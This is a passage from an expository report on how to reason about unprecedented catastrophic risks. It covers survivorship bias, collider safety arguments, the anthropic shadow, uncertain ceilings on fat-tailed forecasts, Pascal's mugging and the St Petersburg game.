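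Rood, Stafford and Rood (2024) found a larger discrepancy with five rocks near the San Andreas fault, where the mean estimate fell by 65%. In Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*, the lead author says that a mismatch this large raises questions about how well scientists understand earthquakes. The rocks show that shaking has been weaker than the model predicted, but they don't explain why, so it is harder to judge whether shaking will stay weaker.

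This evidence is also subject to selection bias, because geologists can study only the rocks that are still standing. In an exchange of letters in *American Scientist*, Freidenfelds and Purvance (2007) discuss whether these might be rare exceptions among many that fell. Suppose 100 equally fragile rocks each had an independent 5% chance of surviving. About five would remain, and a geologist who tested the hazard model on one of them would wrongly reject it. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because rocks at the same site go through the same earthquakes and so do not survive or fall independently. Still, metre-sized fallen blocks lie around the outcrops at Double Rock. Rood and colleagues attribute them to erosion, but if earthquakes toppled some of them, the case for weak shaking is not as strong as it looks.

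### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, some people feared it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, asked five physicists to review the risk. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), they pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing equally energetic collisions for billions of years. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with enough energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to see about 10^17 collisions, so cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions as the whole LHC experiment about 100,000 times over on Earth and about a billion times over on the Sun.

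By the rule of three, the Earth's survival would limit the chance that one LHC programme destroys a planet to about 3 in 100,000. The Sun's survival would lower the limit to 3 in a billion. Both limits assume that cosmic-ray and LHC collisions have the same consequences, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledge an important difference. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so anything heavy they create tends to move slowly and might stay inside the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a particle nearly at rest, and whatever it creates carries on at almost the speed of light, so a dangerous object could have passed through the Earth many times without leaving a trace.

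Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined when the survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence that microscopic black holes are not dangerous. They assumed for the sake of argument that such black holes are stable, although physicists expect them to evaporate almost instantly. Electrical forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is good evidence against danger from charged ones. An uncharged black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, and even the Sun could not stop it.

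They therefore turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a volume like the Earth's. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop an uncharged black hole, which would then consume the star much faster than it could consume the Earth. The LHC could make black holes only if gravity becomes far stronger at very short distances, as it does in some theories with extra dimensions. The speed at which a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to normal:

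- If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies whatever the distance is. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars wherever they were uncertain.

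They list eight suitable white dwarfs, between about 100 million and 2.5 billion years old. A suitable star must have a weak magnetic field, because a strong one would drain energy from the incoming cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the LHC in court, draws attention to how much the argument depends on these eight stars. But the number of stars matters less than the number of collisions. In the cases where the argument needs white dwarfs, each star would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes within 10 million years, even on unfavourable assumptions about the cosmic rays. A mistake in the physics would be a more serious problem than the small number of stars, because it would affect all eight at once.

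The result applies only up to the LHC's energy. Fewer cosmic rays reach higher energies, so when physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to repeat the safety analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

### The anthropic shadow

Nobody could find evidence of their own species' extinction, however likely it had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) therefore argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on history understate the risk of such catastrophes. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the possible past that no observer could have lived to see.

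In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in any million-year period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that humans survive and a 45% chance of extinction. Only one in eleven of the periods that end with humans alive includes an eruption, so survivors who relied on their own history would put the chance of an eruption at 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They reject the collider argument where it relies on the Earth's survival. Their objection doesn't apply to the argument from white dwarfs, because people would still be here to notice if those stars had disappeared.

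Tegmark and Bostrom had already used other planets and stars in this way in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). Nothing has turned the planets from Mercury to Neptune into black holes, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out. In this hypothetical disaster, a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, so nobody could see it coming.

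For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the Earth's age. If such disasters were frequent, most regions of space would be destroyed early, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, and τ the average time between disasters at a given place. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets then follow

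f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if τ were short. Tegmark and Bostrom rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the exponential factor counts dangers from before the planet existed, such as asteroids that could not have hit it yet. If disasters strike only existing planets, at a constant rate, then late planets are as likely as early ones to survive long enough for observers to evolve, and the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. Kent's objection is correct for most disasters, but it weakens the argument much less for vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming later in the region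 it destroyed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom need the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far survivorship bias could distort their limits on extinction risk. They assumed that humans must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone can study the past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is. A species at high risk of extinction would produce observers only if it took the step unusually early, so those observers would find that their species was young. Humanity's 200,000-year past is therefore still evidence of a low risk.

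The distortion is severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If no species could produce scientists in less than 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, even if extinctions typically came every 10,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable is implausible. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

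The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is needed at all. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, starts from the probability of seeing k eruptions in n periods and surviving all of them. With P for the chance of an eruption in each period and Q for the chance of surviving one, it is

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n periods. The value of P that makes this largest is k/n, the observed frequency, whatever Q is. Ćirković and colleagues use the same formula when they extend their own model to several disasters.

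The numbers from their example show where the two sides part. Suppose survivors look back on eleven periods and find one eruption.

| | If P is 1/11 | If P is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humans survive all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 9.9% | 39% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Someone who takes survival for granted will use the middle row and favour the higher risk by about four to one. But survival is much more likely if eruptions are rare, so counting it as evidence leads to the bottom row, which favours the lower risk by about 72 to one.

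Thomas supports the bottom row by imagining a Martian who has watched the Earth and would have seen any extinction. The Martian should clearly count human survival as evidence about the eruption rate. A human who knows the same facts about the Earth should reach the same conclusion, because "I am human" and "I am Martian" are equally compatible with every eruption rate. Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial, because philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence about how many observers there are, and eruptions affect that number.

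Thomas's argument seems stronger, since the middle row discards information that the survivors have. It would also make the adjustments by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues unnecessary, even with a fixed timetable. For vacuum decay, a forecaster could then apply the rule of three directly to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion. A forecaster who remains unsure can double the limits on the risk of natural extinction, and they will still be very low.

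Picking out survivors is still a mistake. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, but it would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen ten people on the diet in their youth and all of them had reached 100. The balanced rocks have the same problem as the centenarians, because geologists look for rocks that are still standing.

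### Processes with no past

A long record of survival is weak evidence about a danger that arose near its end. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction was zero until a century ago and has been 1% ever since. Humanity would still have had a 37% chance of reaching the present, so 200,000 years of survival can't rule this out. Only the last hundred years are evidence about the new risk, and for a century without extinction the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% a year.

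Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which limits the yearly risk of extinction from them to about 1 in 27. That limit is roughly 2,500 times higher than the one for natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the true risk from human activity is well above the natural one. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the most cautious limit Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give for all natural causes.

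A technology that nobody has built has had no trials, so the rule sets no limit. The past is of some use when a new technology makes an old hazard worse. Modern travel, for example, could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

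## When "no known mechanism" is a good reason

For a danger with no track record, a forecaster often has only the no-mechanism argument to rely on. The forecaster can't check its premise 3, that the known mechanisms are all that matter, by examining those mechanisms more closely. But the forecaster can ask how often such arguments turn out to be wrong, and how much the forecast would change if this one were.

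### The chance that the argument fails

A report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the disaster did happen, the argument was probably flawed.

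A ceiling sets P(X | A) to zero, so the whole probability comes from the second term. In the Pareto example with a ceiling at 10,000, the chance of exceeding the ceiling returns to 1% if the argument for it fails and no other limit applies. A forecaster who gives the argument a 1% chance of failing should therefore put the chance of exceeding the ceiling at 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can generally lower a probability as easily as raise it, but when the argument yields a probability near zero, almost any other estimate is higher. They also accept that their own reasoning might be wrong. They calculate that even with a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

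### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on error rates, most of it from medicine. Journals had retracted about one biomedical paper in 16,000, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on serious errors because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and transcription.

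These figures make one in a billion look far too confident for the chance of a flaw, but they don't provide an error rate for ceilings. A rounding mistake rarely overturns a conclusion, and physicists may be more reliable than busy hospital staff. Nor is overlooking a mechanism the same kind of mistake as misplacing a decimal point. For this reason Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its general theory (T), the model built from it (M) and the calculations (C):

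P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 95% and the calculations 99%, the whole argument has a 93% chance of being sound.

In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had every reason to be careful, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The mechanism they missed involved no new physics. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

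### The collider example

One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that opened in 2000, examined whether the collider could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. The analysis put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

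They also point to an actual flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noted that its safety argument ignored the anthropic shadow, and published a corrected limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right that survivors need no such correction, this was not a flaw. Either way, the collider remained safe, so the episode is better evidence that experts overlook objections than that their conclusions are wrong.

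Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of it destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and recommend further work before anyone relies on the safety report alone.

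The weak point in this calculation is P(X | not A), for which nobody has any data. Even if the safety argument is mistaken, a disaster would still require gravity to behave unusually at short distances, and the resulting black holes would have to be stable, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all this well below 0.15%, but would have to defend that estimate without relying on the safety argument, because the estimate assumes that argument has failed.

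*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, a co-author of the black-hole study, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. That figure may be a correct result of the physics, but as an overall probability it would require the two factors in the second term to multiply to less than 10^−40, and no human argument is that reliable.

Several independent arguments can reduce doubt much further than one can. The black-hole study has three, based on evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs, and each is needed only if the ones before it fail. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same two physicists made all three arguments and the arguments share some of the same physics.

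### A small doubt about a ceiling

In the Pareto example the mean is √H, so a ceiling of 10,000 gives a mean of 100 and a ceiling of 100 million gives 10,000. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of the lower ceiling and gives the higher one the remaining 1%:

mean = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 99 + 100 = 199

Allowing a 1% chance that the ceiling is wrong doubles the mean. About half of the new mean comes from outcomes between 10,000 and 100 million, which have a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The median stays at 3.92.

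| Chance that the ceiling of 10,000 is wrong | Mean if the real ceiling is then 1 million | Mean if it is 100 million | Mean if it is 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 1,090 | 100,090 |
| 1% | 109 | 199 | 10,099 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 101 | 200 |

These assumptions are milder than those in the earlier example, where the outcome was a million whenever the ceiling was wrong. Here most outcomes are small under either ceiling.

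A forecaster can be confident in a ceiling and still not be justified in ignoring the chance that it is wrong. If the alternative is a ceiling of 100 million, that chance must be under about 1 in 1,000 to keep the error in the mean below 10%. If the alternative is a trillion, it must be under 1 in 100,000. If there might be no ceiling at all, the mean is infinite, however small the chance.

If the ceiling is a fixed fact about the world, the average of a very long series of outcomes will settle near either 100 or 10,000, not near the mean of 199. An insurer who charges 199 per policy will almost certainly make money, but in the remaining 1% of cases will probably be ruined.

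### What an uncertain ceiling does to the tail

Taleb remarked in 2007 that a bound may exist even though nobody knows where it is. A forecaster in that position might spread belief over many possible ceilings, with higher ones less likely. Suppose an outcome X would follow a fat tail with exponent α, but stops at a ceiling H if it reaches one, and P(H > x) = x^(−β). The result exceeds x only if both X and H do. If they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

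P(result > x) = x^(−α) × x^(−β) = x^(−(α + β))

The tail is thinner but still follows a power law, so the forecast has no ceiling, even though the forecaster is certain that one exists.

Statisticians use the same rule for incomplete records, such as the survival times of patients who leave a study early. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (Necir, Guesmia and Meraghni, 2026) uses it to derive the share of very large values that stopped on their own rather than at the cut-off. In this report's notation, that share is α/(α + β), so if α and β are both 0.5, half of the extreme outcomes would have gone higher without a ceiling. The result does not cover fixed cut-offs, such as the planned end of a study.

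A more realistic version for the worked example puts the ceiling at 10,000 or higher, with P(H > x) = (x/10,000)^(−β) above that point. The mean is then

mean = 199 + 100/(β − 0.5), for β above 0.5

and it is infinite for β of 0.5 or less. The table compares several values of β with a ceiling known to be exactly 10,000.

| Belief about the ceiling | Tail exponent above 10,000 | Chance of exceeding 1 million | Mean |
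|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 in 3,160 | Infinite |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Infinite |
| β = 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 399 |
| β = 2 | 2.5 | 1 in 10 million | 266 |
| Exactly 10,000 | No tail | 0 | 199 |

The 199 in the last row is the mean of the piled-up distribution, because outcomes here stop at the ceiling. It matches the mean in the two-ceiling example only by coincidence. Truncating at the uncertain ceiling instead would lower the far-tail probabilities by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

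For the mean to be finite, β must be greater than 1 − α. At α = 0.5, this means that a ceiling a hundred times higher must be more than ten times less likely to be the true one. Someone who doesn't know the ceiling's order of magnitude would find that hard to justify. Knowing that a ceiling exists is therefore not enough to give the forecast a finite mean.

If the chance that the ceiling exceeds x instead falls exponentially, so does the tail of the forecast. The taper introduced at the start gives exactly this kind of forecast, because it multiplies the survival function by an exponential. Foss, Scheutzow and Tarasenko (2026), in *Only Segmented Heavy Tails Can Produce a Light-Tailed Minimum*, prove a more general version. They call a tail heavy if no exponential bounds it, a definition that includes power laws and some thinner tails. If the belief about an independent ceiling has a heavy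 tail, a power law capped at that ceiling also has a heavy tail.

The exponential taper therefore implies more confidence than its smooth shape suggests. With a scale of 10,000, the probability of a ceiling above 100,000 is about 1 in 22,000, and the probability of a ceiling above a million is about 4 in 10^44. A forecaster who chooses this taper because they are unsure where the ceiling is has in effect ruled out a ceiling more than 100 times the scale.

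When the ceiling H is known precisely, the tail ends there and the mean is finite. A small sample may still behave much as if there were no ceiling, which *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) calls "soft" truncation.

### Mechanisms that turned up later

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could have been shining. Chemical burning would have lasted only a few thousand years. The best source anyone knew was gravity, which releases heat as a body of gas contracts. For a star of mass M, radius R and brightness L, the supply lasts roughly

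time ≈ GM²/(RL)

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Sun this gives about 30 million years. Kelvin allowed for uncertainty and concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. The true figure is about 4.6 billion, because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion. Kelvin had stated the weakness in the argument himself, adding that the Sun would fade within many million years unless there were "sources now unknown to us".

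Kelvin also calculated the age of the Earth from its heat, and got 20 to 40 million years. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, but Kelvin's assumption that the Earth was a solid that lost heat only by conduction probably mattered more. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry, without knowing about radioactivity, showed that the planet could be many times older if heat moved more freely in its interior.

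Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils, rock formations and traces of ancient glaciers appear on both sides of the Atlantic. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Jeffreys was right about the forces, but many geologists also rejected continental drift itself. Arthur Holmes suggested in the late 1920s that slow currents in the hot rock below could carry the continents. Most geologists accepted that the continents move only in the 1960s, when magnetic patterns on the seabed showed that new ocean floor was spreading from ridges.

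Rogue waves are a less clear example. When the French explorer Jules Dumont d'Urville reported waves of about 30 metres in 1826, the physicist François Arago ridiculed the claim, at a time when many scientists thought that waves could not exceed about 9 metres. On 1 January 1995 a laser on the Draupner gas platform in the North Sea measured a wave of about 26 metres, in a storm where the highest third of the waves averaged about 12. By then oceanographers had a standard model in which many small waves add up at random. The chance that a single wave exceeds height h, when the highest third average s, is

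P(wave > h) = e^(−2(h/s)²)

For the Draupner wave, this comes to about 1 in 10,000, and a storm produces several hundred waves an hour. Under the model, such a wave is rare in any given storm but far from impossible. Researchers still disagree about how much other effects contribute, but the early decision to rule out such waves would have been wrong even without those effects.

### Exclusions that held

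The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy was relying on mechanics and a long series of failures. The later law made the exclusion much stronger because it rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of.

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, very light particles, had travelled 730 km from CERN to a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The difference was six times the estimated uncertainty, and the team had spent months looking for a mistake. Most physicists still expected an error, because relativity had passed many precise tests and because neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light-years away had reached the Earth within hours of its light in 1987.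 At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had roughly a thousand times less energy, so the comparison was not decisive. In early 2012 the team traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable.

### What told the cases apart beforehand

| Excluded outcome | Main ground for excluding it | Evidence for it at the time | Was the exclusion right? |
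|---|---|---|---|
| A Sun billions of years old | Energy conservation and a list of energy sources | Slow erosion and thick sediments on Earth | No |
| Moving continents | The two proposed forces were too weak | Matching fossils, rocks and glacial traces | No |
| Waves of 25 metres or more | Limited experience of the open ocean | Reports from ships | No |
| Perpetual motion | Failed attempts, later energy conservation | Inventors' demonstrations | Yes |
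| Faster-than-light neutrinos | Relativity and earlier neutrino observations | One experiment | Yes |

The experts' confidence would not have distinguished these cases, since Kelvin and Jeffreys were among the best physicists of their time and their calculations were largely correct. Relying on a well-tested law would not have distinguished them either, because Kelvin relied on energy conservation as much as the critics of perpetual motion did.

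The more useful test is whether an unknown mechanism would have to break a physical law. A new kind of engine that ran forever would violate energy conservation, but a new source of heat in the Sun would not, so Kelvin's conclusion depended on his having listed every source. That makes his number a process limit, although energy conservation also sets an accounting limit on both the Sun and the engine.

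The amount of independent evidence for the excluded outcome also mattered. Geologists had several independent reasons to think that the Earth was old, and no single error could explain all of Wegener's fossils, rocks and glacial traces. OPERA's result came from one set of instruments, so one loose cable could explain it. When several unrelated observations suggest that something has happened, a missing mechanism is more likely to reflect a gap in the theory than an error in all the observations. Forecasters of unprecedented events usually have no such observations, so they lack one of the best warnings that a ceiling is wrong.

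We can't estimate a failure rate from these five famous cases, because historians remember the exclusions that failed dramatically and mostly forget the thousands that were correct, such as rejections of perpetual motion designs. The cases are also easier to classify now that we know the answers. A physicist who applied the test above in 1862 would have seen that Kelvin's list might be incomplete, but could not have known whether the missing source would double the Sun's age or multiply it by 100.

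### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any statement a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the idea that the Moon is made of green cheese. It deserves a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because if you gave it zero, not even astronauts returning with samples of cheese could change your mind.

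In Bayes' theorem, the new odds on a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by how many times better the evidence fits the hypothesis than its alternative. If a hypothesis starts at odds of one to a million and the evidence fits it a billion times better, the odds become a thousand to one in favour. Odds that start at zero stay at zero, whatever the evidence. A forecaster who truncated the forecast at 10,000 and then sees an outcome of 20,000 can't repair the forecast by updating it and has to make a new one.

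Accounting limits come close to the exception Lindley allowed, because they are nearly true by definition. Process limits are claims about the world, so the rule applies to them in full. The rule requires only a nonzero probability above the ceiling, without specifying how small it should be or how it should be spread over the values there. With a fat tail, the mean depends on both.

### Pascal's mugging

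If a forecaster must leave some probability for every outcome, someone can exploit this by describing one with enormous stakes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny probability gives an expected loss far greater than five dollars. In Nick Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a huge but finite reward.

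The same thing happens with ceilings. At α = 0.5, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ceiling is 10^12 adds 100 to the mean, and a 1 in a billion chance that it is 10^24 adds 1,000. However small a probability the forecaster sets aside for being wrong, someone can make it dominate the mean by proposing a high enough ceiling, even with no evidence for that ceiling.

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, was concerned with a way of assigning probabilities that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million. But a short description can specify a gigantic number. For example, one line is enough to define a tower of exponents made of trillions of threes. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected value does not converge to a finite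 number.

One response is that opposite stories cancel. Ord and colleagues use it against the objection that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that this won't destroy the world. They argue that, with no plausible mechanism in either direction, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. This works for pencils, but the mugger has made a specific threat, which is at least slightly more likely to be true than its opposite. When the stakes are large enough, that slight difference is enough for the mugger's argument to work. Doubts about a ceiling don't cancel either, because they can only add probability above it.

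The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a claim a lower prior probability the larger the effect it describes. Very few people can each be responsible for the fate of N others, so the prior chance of being one of them should be no more than about 1 in N. The probability then shrinks as fast as the stakes grow, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and examined it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

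The penalty has much the same drawback as a probability of zero. If the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power 10^100), the prior probability is so low that no evidence a human brain could take in during a lifetime would overcome it, even if the mugger demonstrates extraordinary powers by tearing open the sky. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a physicist applying the penalty has to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy only because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

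More moderate numbers don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the 100 billion humans who have ever lived could affect 10^80 units of future life, and puts the prior chance of being in such a special position at around 10^−68. Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, which ordinary experience provides almost at once. Evidence can affect behaviour even in the extreme case. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely under the mugger's story than under the alternative, the expected benefit of paying rises from about one life to about a billion, whatever number the mugger named. Yudkowsky finds it odd to pay while still practically certain that the mugger is lying, and would prefer to reconsider the prior if the sky really opened.

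The leverage penalty also does not make the total finite. If the chance of affecting at least N people is 1 in N, the distribution has a fat tail with an exponent of exactly 1, and its mean is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. For ceilings, the equivalent requirement is that β exceed 1 − α, so that belief in higher ceilings falls faster than their effect on the mean grows. Hanson offers a reason for the leverage penalty, but a forecaster who chooses β only to get a finite mean has no reason to think the forecast is correct.

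Others change the decision rule, not the probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 to treat very small probabilities as zero, which is premise 4 of the no-mechanism argument applied to everything. The result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided, since a 1 in 1,000 risk can be divided into a thousand separate risks of 1 in a million each. Another option is to limit how much any outcome can matter, which makes every expected value finite but treats additional deaths beyond some point as almost irrelevant.

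Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that no rule avoids every unwelcome result. Their argument starts with a sure benefit, followed by a series of offers that each reduce the chance of success very slightly in return for a vastly larger prize. Someone who accepts every offer ends up with a minute chance of something enormous, which Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless". Someone who refuses at some point is "timid", and gives up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is to prefer each offer to the one before it but not the final offer to the first, which makes preferences intransitive.

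Many doubts about ceilings, however, don't depend on tiny probabilities as a Pascal's mugging does. A 1% chance that a process model has missed something is an ordinary probability, and evidence can support or undermine it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that concern about AI disaster is not a Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Yudkowsky likewise complained that people had begun to call any high-stakes proposal a Pascal's mugging, whether or not its probability was low.

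A second, looser ceiling can also prevent the mugging. Suppose a process model puts the limit at 10,000 and an accounting limit rules out anything above 100 million. A 1% chance that the model is wrong then raises the mean to 199, and claims that the outcome could reach a trillion have no effect. The accounting limit restricts how much an error in the process model can change the mean. If no such limit is known, the mean depends on how quickly the forecaster's belief in higher ceilings declines as the ceilings rise.

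## Decisions that depend on where the ceiling is put

Premise 4 of the no-mechanism argument lets a forecaster set the probability above the ceiling to zero for the purpose at hand. Depending on that purpose, the ceiling's position can have almost no effect on the decision or determine it almost entirely.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a puzzle that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, a bank tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss k, the player receives 2^k dollars. The chance of that is 2^(−k), so each value of k adds one dollar to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite.

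A real bank can't pay more than it has. If it holds 2^L dollars, the first L values of k still add one dollar each. In every longer run the player takes everything the bank has, and all those runs together add 2^(−L) × 2^L, or one more dollar:

expected payoff = L + 1

With L = 40, the bank holds about a trillion dollars and the game is worth $41. If the bank were ten times richer, the game would be worth $44, so a rough guess at the bank's wealth is good enough.

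The ceiling matters so little here because the tail exponent is exactly 1, which makes the mean grow only with the logarithm of the ceiling. If the prize is 4^k dollars, the exponent falls to 0.5, as in the Pareto example. The game is then worth about $3.1 million with the same trillion-dollar bank and $9.4 million with a bank ten times richer, although half the players still win only $4.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, the original game is worth $4 to a player with no other wealth, and the version with larger prizes is worth $16, even if the bank is infinitely rich. But with losses, each further dollar matters more as a person gets poorer, so the far tail can count for more than its value in money.

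### Medians, averages and design standards

The table shows what happens to the truncated Pareto distribution of the worked examples when the ceiling moves from 10,000 to 100,000.

| What the forecaster needs | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.92 | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 1.07 |
| 99th percentile | 2,525 | 5,800 | 2.3 |
| Expected loss | 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
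| Level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded | 9,805 | 93,981 | 9.6 |

As before, the ceiling hardly affects the median but matters a great deal for the expected loss.

The last row gives the kind of number engineers use as a design standard, and it depends on the ceiling even more than the expected loss does. The standard allows a 0.01% chance, far less than the 1% or 0.3% of probability that the two ceilings remove, so the design level is just below the ceiling in both cases. The engineer is in effect designing for the ceiling, as dam builders did openly with probable maximum precipitation. If the standard allowed a 10% chance, the design level would barely change between the two ceilings, at 84 and 95.

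### The dismal theorem

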